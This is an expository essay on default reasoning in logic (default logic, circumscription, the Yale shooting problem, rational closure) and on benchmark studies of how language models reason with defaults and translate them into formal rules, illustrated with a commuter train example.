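Some sets of rules have no extension. Suppose all commuters take the 7:40 whenever they can assume it will be uncrowded, and by doing so they make it crowded. The rule has "uncrowded" as its justification and "crowded" as its conclusion. Applying the rule contradicts its justification, and not applying it leaves step 3 unfinished.

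This can't happen with what Reiter calls normal rules, whose justification and conclusion are the same, as in the train rule. He originally claimed that all naturally occurring defaults were normal. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, withdrew the claim after finding that normal rules can interact to give conclusions that nobody would accept.

### McCarthy's abnormality predicate

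Circumscription, which McCarthy first used to rule out sea monsters and missing oars, keeps "normally" inside an ordinary formula. The formula uses a predicate *ab*, for "abnormal":

*scheduled*(*x*) ∧ ¬*ab*(*x*) → *runs*(*x*)

A scheduled train runs unless it is abnormal. By itself, this rule is no better than the list of exceptions, because the program can't prove that the 7:40 is not abnormal. Circumscription adds the assumption that no more things are abnormal than the facts require. In logic, a model is a situation in which all the formulas are true. A model is minimal if no other model's set of abnormal things is a proper subset of its own. A conclusion follows by circumscription if it is true in every minimal model.

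If the program has no information about a strike, there is a model in which there is no strike, the 7:40 runs, and nothing is abnormal. In any model where the 7:40 is scheduled but doesn't run, the train is abnormal, so that model is not minimal. The program therefore concludes that the train will run. Adding the fact that there is a strike eliminates every model in which the train runs. The 7:40 is then abnormal in all the remaining models, and the program concludes that it won't run.

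This calculation compared models with a strike to models without one. If the program instead held the strike fixed, it would compare models with a strike only to each other. One of the minimal models would then contain a strike, and the program could no longer conclude that the train will run. As with a "what if" question, the answer depends on a choice about what stays fixed, which the English sentence doesn't specify.

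A single abnormality predicate would also be too coarse, because a train that is unusually late may still have a normal buffet car. McCarthy therefore gives each default its own aspect, writing *ab*(*aspect1*(*x*)), *ab*(*aspect2*(*x*)) and so on.

### When defaults conflict

Reiter and Criscuolo discuss two rules, that Quakers are typically pacifists and that Republicans typically are not. John is both a Quaker and a Republican. If a program applies the Quaker rule first, it concludes that John is a pacifist, and the Republican rule no longer applies. If it applies the Republican rule first, it concludes that he is not. The two orders give two different extensions, and the logic provides no way to choose between them. Logicians call this the Nixon diamond, after Richard Nixon, who was both. Circumscription gives two minimal models, with John as an abnormal Quaker in one and an abnormal Republican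 in the other.

A sceptical program accepts only what is true in every extension, so it has no opinion about John's pacifism. A credulous program accepts anything that is true in at least one. Reiter and Criscuolo think that having no opinion is right here, and they rewrite the rules so that there is only one extension:

```
Quaker(x) : not Republican(x) and pacifist(x)
---------------------------------------------
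                 pacifist(x)
```

With a matching change to the Republican rule, neither applies to someone who is both.

Other conflicts of the same form should be resolved in favor of one rule. Full-time students are typically not employed, and adults typically are. If John is an adult and a full-time student, Reiter and Criscuolo would assume that he has no job, so they add an exception for full-time students to the rule about adults and leave the other rule unchanged. The two pairs of rules have the same logical form, and only knowledge of the subject shows that they need different exceptions.

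When two rules conflict, the more specific one should often take precedence. Canadians are typically native English speakers, but Quebecois, who are all Canadians, typically are not, so someone from Quebec is probably not a native English speaker. *On the Comparison of Theories* (Poole, 1985) makes this preference part of the logic, so that general knowledge applies only where there is nothing more specific. The preference also settles the case of the strike, because "scheduled trains normally don't run on strike days" concerns only some scheduled trains and so overrides "scheduled trains normally run".

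Specificity doesn't help with the Nixon diamond, because neither group contains the other. Someone can rank the defaults instead. *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1986) briefly explores prioritised circumscription, in which a program minimises the most important kinds of abnormality first. A travel service might rank "the operator's notices are accurate" above "the printed timetable is in force". The program can then resolve a conflict between the two, but someone who knows which source is more reliable has to provide the ranking.

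Rewriting rules by hand also makes it harder to add a default to a database than to add a new fact. Whoever adds a rule about members of a peace campaign has to check it against the rules about Quakers and Republicans, and perhaps change those too.

### The gun that unloads itself

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published the Yale shooting problem in 1986. It concerns the default assumption that facts persist, which McCarthy calls the "common-sense law of inertia". Each change counts as an abnormality, so circumscription minimizes changes.

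At the start, Fred is alive and a gun is unloaded. Someone loads the gun, waits, and shoots at Fred. Loading makes the gun loaded, and shooting kills Fred if the gun is loaded. For simplicity, we assume the shot leaves the gun loaded. People expect Fred to die, but there are two minimal models.

| | Start | After loading | After waiting | After shooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected model: gun | unloaded | loaded | loaded | loaded |
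| Expected model: Fred | alive | alive | alive | dead |
| Unexpected model: gun | unloaded | loaded | unloaded | unloaded |
| Unexpected model: Fred | alive | alive | alive | alive |

In the expected model, the gun changes during loading and Fred changes during the shooting. In the unexpected model, the gun changes during loading and again during the wait, so the shot does nothing. Each model has two changes, and neither set of changes contains the other. Both models are therefore minimal, and the program can't conclude that Fred dies.

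A traveller's ticket can disappear in the same way. Suppose the traveller buys a ticket on Wednesday, waits, and boards the train on Friday. Minimising change also allows a model in which the ticket vanishes on Thursday and the traveller never leaves home. This model adds one change, the loss of the ticket, but removes another, the traveller's change of location.

One early fix was to assume that changes happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer for Fred, because the gun stays loaded during the wait. But it fails when someone parks a car and finds it missing two days later, because it implies the car vanished at the last possible moment.

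Causal repairs work better. In 1987 Vladimir Lifschitz proposed minimising the list of what causes what, instead of minimising changes. The expected model needs two causal laws, that loading makes a gun loaded and that shooting a loaded gun at Fred kills him. The law about shooting stays on the list even if Fred survives, so the unexpected model needs both laws too. It also needs a third, that waiting unloads a gun, so its list is not minimal.

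Erik Sandewall instead marked which facts each action is allowed to change, and minimised those marks. The successor state axioms used for the traveller's ticket also rule out the unexpected model, because they list everything that can unload a gun, and waiting is not on the list. In 1990, McCarthy considered Lifschitz's treatment the best, though he was not yet fully satisfied with any treatment. Logicians now generally regard the original problem as solved. All these solutions need information about causes, which the sentence "things normally stay as they are" does not contain.

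### Which conclusions should follow?

Each of these logics gives its own set of conclusions. In 1990 Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor approached the matter from the other side, by asking what rules any sensible reasoning with defaults should obey. They wrote *a* |~ *b* for "if *a*, then normally *b*". Three of their rules are:

- **And.** If *a* |~ *b* and *a* |~ *c*, then *a* |~ *b* ∧ *c*.
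- **Or.** If *a* |~ *c* and *b* |~ *c*, then *a* ∨ *b* |~ *c*.
- **Cautious monotonicity.** If *a* |~ *b* and *a* |~ *c*, then *a* ∧ *b* |~ *c*.

Cautious monotonicity means that confirming something you already expected should not make you give up anything else. Default logic can break this rule. Suppose that Ann normally attends a meeting, and that if Ann or Bob attends, then normally Ann does not. With no other information, only the first default can apply, so a program concludes that Ann attends, and therefore that Ann or Bob attends. But if someone then states as a fact that Ann or Bob attends, the program can apply the second default first and conclude that Ann does not attend. This creates a second extension, so a sceptical program no longer concludes that Ann attends. The two defaults are odd together, but default logic allows them.

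Default logic also doesn't follow the Or rule. Suppose the 7:40 normally runs on Fridays and normally runs on Saturdays, and the traveller knows only that the journey is on one of those two days. Neither prerequisite is among the program's beliefs, so neither default applies, and the program can't conclude that the 7:40 will run. *Conditioning on disjunctive knowledge* (Neufeld and Horton, 2013) defends this behaviour. It argues that we should sometimes draw a different conclusion from "*a* or *b*" than from either alone, and that being able to represent the difference is an advantage of Reiter's original logic.

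If "normally" means at least 75% of the time, the Or rule can fail. Suppose eight trains are both express and electric, and all eight are punctual. Two more are express only, two are electric only, and all four are late. Then 80% of express trains and 80% of electric trains are punctual, but only 67% of trains that are express or electric are.

The rules of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor are also too weak in one respect. From "scheduled trains normally run", they don't give "scheduled red trains normally run", because red trains might be an exception. Lehmann and Magidor later proposed rational closure, which treats extra details as irrelevant unless there is a reason not to. It ranks the defaults by how exceptional the cases they describe are. Take three defaults:

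- Scheduled trains run.
- Scheduled trains appear on the departure board.
- Scheduled trains on strike days don't run.

If all three held without exception, there could be no scheduled train on a strike day, because it would both run and not run. The default about strike days therefore describes an exceptional case and goes into a higher rank. To answer a question, a program starts with all the defaults. If they make the situation in the question impossible, it drops those in the lowest rank and tries again.

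A scheduled red train is possible under all three defaults, so the program concludes that it runs. A scheduled train on a strike day isn't possible under all three, so the program drops the two general defaults and concludes from the remaining one that the train doesn't run. The more specific rule therefore takes priority without anyone ranking the defaults by hand. For the Nixon diamond, the program drops both defaults and draws no conclusion.

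But the program has also dropped the default about the departure board, so it can no longer conclude that the train appears there, although a strike gives no reason to doubt it. Under rational closure, we likewise can't conclude that penguins have wings from the default that birds do. Logicians call this the drowning problem, and later refinements avoid it by keeping as many of the general defaults as consistency allows.

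### How hard the calculations are

Every known method for checking whether a set of formulas is consistent takes, in the worst case, time that grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no facts. A program that uses default logic must run this check for each justification, and it may also have to try many combinations of rules. Twenty separate conflicts like the Nixon diamond produce 2²⁰ extensions, more than a million.

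Georg Gottlob showed in 1992 that deciding whether at least one extension contains a given conclusion is complete for a class of problems called Σ₂ᵖ. This means that one hard search is nested inside another. Even if a program could check consistency instantly, it would still have to search over the rules, which is as hard as checking consistency in classical logic. Deciding whether every extension contains the conclusion is as hard as deciding whether at least one does.

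That result is for propositional logic, which can't express "all trains" or "some trains". In a logic that can, no program can always decide whether a default applies, because that requires establishing that the contrary can't be proved. In ordinary predicate logic, a program that searches long enough will find any proof that exists, but no general method can establish that there is none.

These are worst cases, and a few rules about a train journey are easy to reason with. Programmers usually restrict the language, for example to rules about a finite list of named trains, and modern solvers handle many large problems in such languages. The difficulty also depends on the logic. Ranking *n* defaults for rational closure takes at most about *n*² classical consistency checks, with no search over extensions.

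### Reading "normally" as "very probably"

We could instead read "trains normally run" as "the probability that a train runs is high". Probabilities are non-monotonic in the required sense, because news of a strike can lower the probability that the 7:40 runs. McCarthy expected any complete formal account of probabilistic reasoning to be non-monotonic, but he complained that nobody had worked out exactly which probability statements should replace the defaults.

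The main difficulty appears when an argument uses many defaults. Suppose each default holds independently with the same probability. The table shows the probability that all of them hold.

| Number of defaults | Each holds with probability 0.95 | Each holds with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

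A plan that relies on 20 things, each 95% certain, will probably fail. A program using default logic would still conclude that all 20 hold, and just as firmly as it concludes that any one of them does. The And rule of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor has the same effect.

Independence is also an assumption. If one cause, such as bad weather, accounts for every failure, ten defaults that each hold with probability 0.95 can all hold together with that same probability. If no two ever fail together, the probability that all ten hold is 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

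The lottery paradox is the extreme case. Each of 1,000 tickets will almost certainly lose, but it doesn't follow that all of them will lose, because one must win. Neufeld and Horton note that many writers have found this paradox in default logics. If birds typically fly and penguins don't, a typical bird is not a penguin. By the same reasoning, it is not an ostrich or a member of any other group that is unusual in some way. If every bird belongs to at least one such group, no bird is typical.

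A conclusion can also be improbable even when each step leading to it is highly probable. In Reiter and Criscuolo's example, high school dropouts are typically adults, and adults are typically employed, but we shouldn't conclude that dropouts are typically employed. Suppose that of 1,000 adults, 900 are employed and 50 are dropouts. All 50 dropouts could be among the 100 adults without jobs. The problem remains even when the first step has no exceptions. All 21-year-olds are adults, and adults are typically married, but we wouldn't assume that a 21-year-old is married.

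The philosopher Ernest Adams, and later Judea Pearl, avoided the shrinking numbers by reading a default as a probability that can be as close to 1 as one likes. The probability that any fixed number of defaults all hold can then also be made as close to 1 as one likes, so the And rule is safe. But a real train is punctual at a fixed rate, such as 95%, which can't be assumed to be arbitrarily close to 1. Another approach attaches a maximum error rate to each rule and adds the rates up. A conclusion that uses ten rules with maximum error rates of 5% each may then be wrong up to half the time, but the user can at least see that limit.

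Some defaults aren't based on probability. Antoniou mentions the presumption of innocence, under which a court assumes that the accused is innocent unless there is evidence otherwise. Courts would keep this default even if most defendants were guilty, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. A majority also doesn't always justify a default. Reiter and Criscuolo point out that even if most voters prefer Carter, we wouldn't assume that Maureen does just because she is a voter. As a test, they suggest rewording the sentence with "typically". "Typically, birds fly" sounds right, but "typically, voters prefer Carter" does not.

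### What is lost before the logic begins

These difficulties all concern rules that someone has already written down. Logicians have workable solutions to most of them, though a person often still has to supply a ranking or a list of causes. None of these solutions addresses the translation problem of working out which rule an English sentence expresses.

Linguists call sentences like "birds fly", "birds lay eggs" and "mosquitoes carry malaria" generics. These three have the same grammatical form, and people accept them all as true, but for different reasons. Most birds fly. Only adult females lay eggs, so most birds probably don't. Yet "birds are female" sounds false, even though every bird that lays eggs is female. Only a small minority of mosquitoes carry malaria.

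Reiter's rule for "birds fly" lets us sensibly conclude that Tweety the bird flies. A rule of the same form for "mosquitoes carry malaria" lets us conclude that the mosquito on your arm is infected. Reiter and Criscuolo's test rules out this second default because "typically, mosquitoes carry malaria" is false, but we still need an account of what the original sentence means.

Linguists and philosophers disagree about what makes a generic sentence true. Ariel Cohen kept the idea of a majority but changed the comparison. On his account, "birds lay eggs" is true because most birds that produce offspring do so by laying eggs, and "mosquitoes carry malaria" is true because a mosquito is more likely to carry it than an insect chosen at random. Sarah-Jane Leslie argued that no single proportion is involved. She holds that people accept a generic more readily if it describes something characteristic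 of a kind, such as how it reproduces, or a danger they would want to be warned about.

Her view fits a sentence the traveller might hear from a colleague, such as "The 7:40 gets cancelled on Fridays." The colleague may say this as a warning after five cancellations in a year. A program that stores the sentence as a default will predict that this Friday's train won't run. If it had made the same prediction on each of that year's 52 Fridays, it would have been wrong 47 times.

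Even when a speaker says "normally", the exceptions remain unstated. "Trains normally run on Fridays" may or may not be meant to cover public holidays. In a country where drivers strike every month, the speaker may have taken strikes into account. Reiter's rule and McCarthy's formula both work without a list of exceptions, but someone still has to enter the fact that a strike stops the trains. Otherwise, entering news of a strike won't change the program's prediction that the 7:40 will run.

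One remedy is to write in a controlled natural language, a version of a language with a limited grammar and vocabulary. Some are designed so that a program can translate every sentence into logic in exactly one way. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (Gao, 2019) surveys three of these. In Attempto Controlled English, "a customer enters a card with a code" always means that the customer uses the code to enter the card, and never that the card has a code on it. The software can also paraphrase a sentence so that the writer can check the interpretation and reword the sentence if necessary.

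A fixed reading can differ from the natural one. For example, in "Brad is an actor. He is handsome", the software links "he" to "an actor" instead of "Brad". Few of these languages supported defaults when Gao wrote the survey. Computer-Processable Language excludes words such as "probably" and "mostly" because it uses classical first-order logic, which can't represent them.

Processable English, or PENG, is an exception. It treats a sentence as a default if it contains a word such as "generally", "normally" or "typically". Following its pattern, "scheduled trains normally run" would become

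```
runs(X) ← scheduled(X), not ab(d(X)), not ¬runs(X)
```

Here `not` means there is no evidence for something, and `¬` means it is false. Under this rule, a train runs if it is scheduled, there is no evidence that it is abnormal in this respect, and there is no evidence that it doesn't run. The rule combines McCarthy's abnormality predicate with a check like Reiter's.

PENG also requires the writer to choose between two kinds of exception, which ordinary English often leaves unclear. A strong exception reverses the conclusion, as when the operator has cancelled a train. A weak exception only withdraws it, as when a strike may affect a train, so nobody knows yet whether it will run. In Gao's example, parents normally care about their child. John is a strong exception because, according to the text, he does not care about Sam. Alice is a weak exception because she is absent, so the program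 doesn't conclude either that she cares about Sam or that she doesn't.

The sentence that makes absence a weak exception shows how difficult such a language can be to write. Under this rule, a parent "abnormally cares about the child" if there is no evidence that the parent is not absent. An ordinary reader would think that the parent cares in some strange way. It is also easy to miss that the double negative makes any parent count as abnormal unless there is evidence that they are present. The program's output lists John as abnormal for this reason too, although the text doesn't say that he is absent.

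A similar sentence about strikes would make every train abnormal until shown to be unaffected, so the program would again have to prove no strike affected the 7:40 before predicting that it will run, unless the writer added a rule that trains not listed as affected are unaffected. This exact translation into logic would not express what the writer meant by "normally".

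## Can language models reason with defaults, or translate them into logic?

Language models may avoid the problem of translating defaults into logic, because they learn common sense from text instead of from axioms. Nobody writes them a rule for "normally", but their training text shows people expecting trains to run until they hear otherwise, and the models often answer as if they had the rule.

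Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe the contrast behind this idea: a rule is an explicit instruction in a system built on logic, but a learned disposition to give certain outputs for certain inputs in a neural network. Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, are more sceptical about what models have learned. They write that current language models seem to have difficulty with exceptions, and want to combine neural networks with formal logic. That is a general judgement, but other researchers have tested how models handle defaults.

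### Do models treat "birds fly" as a default?

Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on 20 patterns of default reasoning, most of them with generics such as "birds fly". They wrote 20 yes-or-no questions for each pattern. To check that the models weren't just recalling facts, they also wrote versions with invented words, such as "Zarpies live in the ocean". One pattern looks like this:

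```
Heavy blocks are on the table.
Block A is heavy, and so is block B.
Block A is somewhere else.
--------------------------------------
Block B is on the table.
```

If *Gen*(*F*, *G*) means "*F*s are *G*", the general form is

*Gen*(*F*, *G*), *F*(*a*), *F*(*b*), ¬*G*(*a*) ∴ *G*(*b*)

The models had to say whether the conclusion follows "defeasibly", meaning it is reasonable but open to withdrawal. The expected answer is yes, because one misplaced block gives no reason to think another is misplaced. On average, the models gave this answer 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

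The pattern assumes that exceptions are independent, which makes it less convincing for trains. Suppose that scheduled trains run, the 7:40 and the 8:10 are both scheduled, and the 7:40 isn't running. A sensible traveller would hesitate to conclude that the 8:10 is running, because the same problem may have stopped both. A model that answers no could therefore be right about trains even though the logicians' standard counts its answer as wrong. Kirkpatrick and Sterken took their expected answers from experts and note that ordinary people sometimes draw different conclusions.

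Their main scores cover 15 patterns they considered uncontroversial, and range from 6.5% for Code Llama 34B to 96.5% for Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.0%, and several versions of GPT-4 scored over 90%. The best models of that period could therefore handle simple defaults when they answered with a single word.

The models often did worse when asked to reason step by step first. Among the 18 that had scored above 75%, accuracy fell by an average of 11.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15.7. Without three older models (Yi Chat 34B and two versions of Llama 2), the average drop is 5.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost only 0.3 points, and one version of GPT-4o gained 17.4.

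Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the incorrect step-by-step answers of three models. In some, the model treated a generic as a claim about every member of the kind. In others, it required a deductive proof where the question called only for a reasonable conclusion, or rejected a default because it might not hold often enough. In some answers, the steps were sound but the final "yes" or "no" contradicted them.

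The researchers tested the confusion between "birds fly" and "all birds fly" more directly by asking models whether a conclusion follows deductively. "Chuck is cute" follows deductively from "All cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", but not if the first premise is only "Cats are cute". For this pattern, the models on average answered yes about 75% of the time with either premise. A model that treats "trains run on Fridays" as "all trains run on Fridays" would not allow for exceptions such as a strike.

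Kirkpatrick and Sterken acknowledge another possible explanation for that result, which is that some of the models may have tended to say yes. The models also said yes to about 80% of the questions about reasonable conclusions. Some of the other comparisons are also hard to interpret. For example, if all heavy blocks are on the table and heavy block A is not, the premises contradict each other, and "Block B is on the table" follows only because anything follows from a contradiction. A model that answers no may still understand "all".

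### Newer models and changing evidence

Studies from 2024 had already found such problems in earlier models. In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) took generics that seven open models had accepted, such as "Birds fly", and asked about them again after mentioning an exception, such as "Penguins don't fly". All seven models then agreed less often, although people normally still accept that birds fly. Supporting examples such as "Owls fly" also lowered agreement. Leidinger and colleagues describe the response to exceptions as non-monotonic, but by their own definition, someone who gives up "Birds fly" on learning about penguins is reasoning classically.

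*Benchmarking Defeasible Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Tachmazidis, Batsakis and Antoniou, 2024) translated rules from defeasible logic, where some rules can override others, into English sentences with "typically". GPT-4o correctly followed a chain of eight defaults and resolved conflicts when told which rule took priority. It made seven errors in 32 tests, six of them on two sets of rules in which one default could block the next.

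*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) gave nine newer models a set of defaults about things with made-up names, then revealed new facts one at a time and asked after each whether a conclusion still held. Once GPT-5.1 had accepted a conclusion, its next answer was right about 97% of the time when the new fact supported that conclusion, but only 3.5% of the time when the new fact defeated it.

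Some models correctly identified the effect of the new fact but did not apply it to the conclusion. GPT-5-mini identified that a defeating fact weakened the conclusion in 95.4% of cases, but gave the right answer about the conclusion in only 20.3%. In the traveller's case, that would be like answering that a strike makes the journey less likely to succeed, but still answering that the traveller will make the meeting.

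Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points less accurate on defeating facts than on supporting ones, but writing out its reasoning before answering cut the gap to 1 point. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, yet its gap on the same kind of problem was 67 points. It had no gap when the defaults concerned properties passed down from a category to its members, so the form of the problem matters too.

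*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,440 puzzles about conflicting arguments. The puzzles use ASPIC+, a framework in which arguments consist of premises and rules, some arguments attack others, and rankings help decide which attacks succeed. A model might have to work out which conclusions survive, or add a rule that changes the outcome. An answer counted as a success only if every part was right. The table gives success rates for four of the models at the lowest and highest reasoning settings.

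| Model | Lowest setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.5 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 48.3 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 28.4 | 39.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.4 | 29.0 |

More reasoning therefore usually helped, unlike in the 2025 study. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did slightly better at its medium setting than at its highest. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best result, 82.4%, but the study did not include Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models, so it doesn't show how well the strongest current models do.

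The strict scoring also hides a lot of partly correct work. When asked which conclusions survive, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged a partial score of 89.7 out of 100, but got every conclusion right in only 34.2% of the puzzles. For the traveller, a single error of this kind could change the answer from no to yes.

The puzzles use two ways of ranking arguments. Suppose a colleague has heard a rumour of a strike. The argument that the train won't run has two steps, from the rumour to a strike and from the strike to no train. Under the last-link rule, only the final default counts, and "trains don't run on strike days" is a strong one. Under the weakest-link rule, the argument is only as strong as the rumour. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9% of the last-link puzzles and 71.8% of the weakest-link ones. The two sets of puzzles were different, so the ranking rule may not explain the whole difference in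 scores.

Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on newly generated puzzles. Its success rate on unseen puzzles rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. But on a separate test of belief revision, the model almost never dropped an earlier conclusion when new evidence required it to, before or after training.

The DeReLab and ArgGYM results are little evidence of how well models handle everyday defaults. Made-up names and symbols keep a model from relying on what it has read about trains, so these tests measure how well it applies stated rules. A model could fail them and still answer correctly that a strike stops trains. But even a model that handled every default correctly would not show the traveller which ones it had used.

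### From written reasoning to formulas

One way to bring those defaults into view is to translate the model's written reasoning into logic and look for gaps. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, do this one step at a time. For each step, their system does the following:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula, adding new symbols if the existing ones aren't enough.
2. A solver, which is a conventional program for checking formulas, tests whether the new formula contradicts those already accepted. If it does, the system reports a contradiction.
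3. If the formula follows from those already accepted, the system accepts it.
4. Otherwise, a language model proposes premises from the question, a source document or common sense. The system translates these too and discards any that contradict what it has accepted.
5. The solver checks whether the remaining premises close the gap. If they don't, the system reports the step as ungrounded.

Another model can then judge whether the premises are acceptable. The system also reports any step that it cannot translate.

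In Feng and colleagues' example, a model reasons that Charlie, who was born in 2005, is at most 18 years old in 2023. The birth year alone does not imply this, because no accepted formula connects birth years with ages. The system therefore adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.

The traveller's question has a similar gap. Suppose the model reasons that the 7:40 is due at 9:35, that the walk takes 15 minutes, and that the traveller therefore reaches the door at 9:50. After the first two steps, the check could go like this:

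```
accepted:  due = 9:35
           walk = 15 minutes
step:      door = 9:50             does not follow
added:     door = arrival + walk
           arrival = due           "the train is on time"
step:      door = 9:50             follows
```

Before the system adds the premises, the accepted formulas allow the train to be late. "The train is on time" rules this out, so it appears in the list of premises that the traveller can read. A belief graph could omit it, because a language model judges whether the graph's premises are enough, while a solver uses only the formulas it receives.

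The premise that the traveller sees depends on how the model words its reasoning. Concluding that the traveller arrives at exactly 9:50 requires assuming that the train is exactly on time, but concluding that they arrive by ten requires assuming only that it is at most ten minutes late. The system does not look for the weakest sufficient premise, so it could support the second conclusion with "The train is on time" and show the traveller a stricter condition than the answer requires.

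### How much reasoning passes the check?

Feng and colleagues tested the system on three sets of questions, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the translation. ProofWriter contains small, artificial sets of facts and rules, BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts, and LegalBench-SARA is about US tax law. A chain of reasoning passed only if every step passed. The last column of the table follows from their other figures.

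| Questions | Chains that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers among those that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| LegalBench-SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

Between 55% and 85% of the chains therefore contained at least one step that the system could not translate, could not support, or found contradictory. The most common problem was a lack of support. In one ProofWriter example, a model correctly stated that a mouse eats a tiger, then added that no other animal eats anything. The system found no support for this second claim, which was false because a rabbit in the text eats a dog. The model didn't need the claim for its answer.

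Feng and colleagues' claim that a pass strongly predicts a correct answer holds for ProofWriter but not for BioASQ, where 84% of the answers were correct after a pass and 80% after a failure. Only about 86 BioASQ chains passed, so the difference could be due to chance. A failed check often means the reasoning relied on something unstated, and the answer can still be right.

Supplying premises made a large difference. When the researchers switched this part off, only 3.3% of the ProofWriter chains, 2.9% of the BioASQ chains and 0.6% of the tax-law chains passed, even though the models had written out their steps.

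Depending on the question set, a judge model rated 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable and 77% to 81% necessary for the step they supported. Someone reading the list would therefore have to pick out the roughly one-fifth of assumptions that are unnecessary.

Feng and colleagues also showed the model the results of the check and asked it to revise its reasoning. The share of reasoning chains that passed the check rose to 60.1% for ProofWriter, 33.4% for BioASQ and 25.2% for tax law, but the share of correct answers changed by less than two percentage points on each dataset.

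### What the solver cannot check

A solver cannot check whether its formulas mean the same as the original English. Suppose the timetable reads "arrives 9:35". If the language model translates this as `arrival = 9:35` instead of `due = 9:35`, the traveller's arrival at 9:50 follows from that and the walking time. The system then needs no further assumption, so "the train is on time" never appears in the list. The assumption is now in the translation, where the traveller is unlikely to look for it.

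Feng and colleagues' example contains a similar slip. They write that if the model had claimed Charlie was at most 15, the system would have reported a contradiction with the premise about birth years. But that premise implies only that he is at most 18. Someone who is at most 15 is also at most 18, so the two formulas are consistent. The solver would determine that the claim does not follow, and the system would search for a premise to support it.

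Another of their examples involves connexin hemichannels, pores in cell membranes that, according to the source, let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass). The system reported a contradiction with the claim that these pores could also carry larger drug molecules, on the grounds that they admit "only" molecules up to that size. The English premise in its list does not include "only". A reader might well infer the limit, but the same source also mentions the delivery of large molecules through such channels, so the contradiction may come from the translation, not the reasoning.

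The system asks a language model for whatever premise would support a given step, so a bad step can also receive a bad premise. If a step puts the traveller at the door at 9:40, the missing premise could be "the 7:40 arrives ten minutes early". This contradicts none of the accepted formulas, so only the judge model could reject it. The premise can even repeat the step. In the example about Charlie, the first premise is identical to the first step, which is harmless because the premise comes from the question. If "the traveller arrives at 9:50" were supplied as common sense to support the same statement, the step would be supported only by itself, and the traveller would learn nothing from the premise.

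The system's logic also has no place for "normally". A premise such as "trains arrive when they are due" becomes a formula about all trains:

∀*x* (*arrival*(*x*) = *due*(*x*))

Suppose the source document says that last Tuesday's 7:40 was 20 minutes late. If the system has already accepted that fact, it has to discard the premise, because one late train contradicts a rule about all trains. The traveller's step would then count as ungrounded, even though one late train last week is no reason to expect another on Friday. A premise about Friday's train alone would avoid the contradiction but would not show that it rests on a general default.

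The order of the steps matters too. If the system has accepted that the 7:40 runs, and a later step is that a strike has cancelled it, the solver finds a contradiction. The system keeps the earlier formula and marks the later step as the error, whereas a person would accept the cancellation and drop the assumption that the 7:40 runs.

The system also has difficulty with words such as "might", because its formulas can state that something is so but not that it is possible. In a tax-law example, it could not translate a step saying that there "might be jurisdictional implications". When told this, the model deleted the step, and the revised reasoning passed. The deletion made no difference to the tax question, but deleting "the train might be late" in the same way would remove a caveat that the traveller needed.

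### Translating into rules with exceptions

Other systems translate English into a logic that allows exceptions. Many of them use answer set programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules and a solver looks for sets of conclusions that fit them. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) includes a rule of this kind in one of its test prompts: `q(X)` holds if `p(X)` holds and nothing shows `r(X)`. Applied to the train, such rules might be

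```
scheduled(t740).
runs(X)    :- scheduled(X), not cancelled(X).
in_time(X) :- runs(X), not late(X).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and `not` means "there is no evidence for", as in the PENG rule. The solver concludes that the 7:40 runs and that the traveller is in time, and it withdraws both conclusions if someone adds `cancelled(t740)`.

This notation suits the traveller because each `not` marks an assumption behind the answer. A program could collect these assumptions and report, "Yes, assuming that the 7:40 is not cancelled and not late." However, the list can only contain exceptions that someone has written into the rules. The program also assumes that there is no cancellation or delay unless its data includes one, which is reasonable on an ordinary Friday but risky if nobody has checked the operator's notices.

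Language models can already write answer set programs with some success. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), a model translates a problem into a program, a solver runs it, and the model uses the solver's feedback to correct it. This improved results by an average of 52% in relative terms over models without the method, equivalent to raising a score from 50% to 76%. The researchers attribute most of the gain to the repeated corrections, and report a particular advantage on problems with defaults and exceptions. *Bridging Natural Language and ASP* (2025) combines a language model with a parser that turns sentences into structured representations of their meaning.

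A language model can also do the initial reasoning itself and leave only the conflicts between arguments to a formal program. Deveci and colleagues mention one such system from 2026, LLM-ASPIC+, in which a separate component decides which of the conflicting arguments win. Someone still has to supply the rankings, as with ranked defaults.

A better logic does not guarantee a better translation. The solver's feedback can reveal that a program is badly formed or has no solution, but a program can run without errors and still misrepresent the English. If the model leaves out `not late(X)`, the solver reports no error, and the answer again depends on the unstated assumption that the train is on time.

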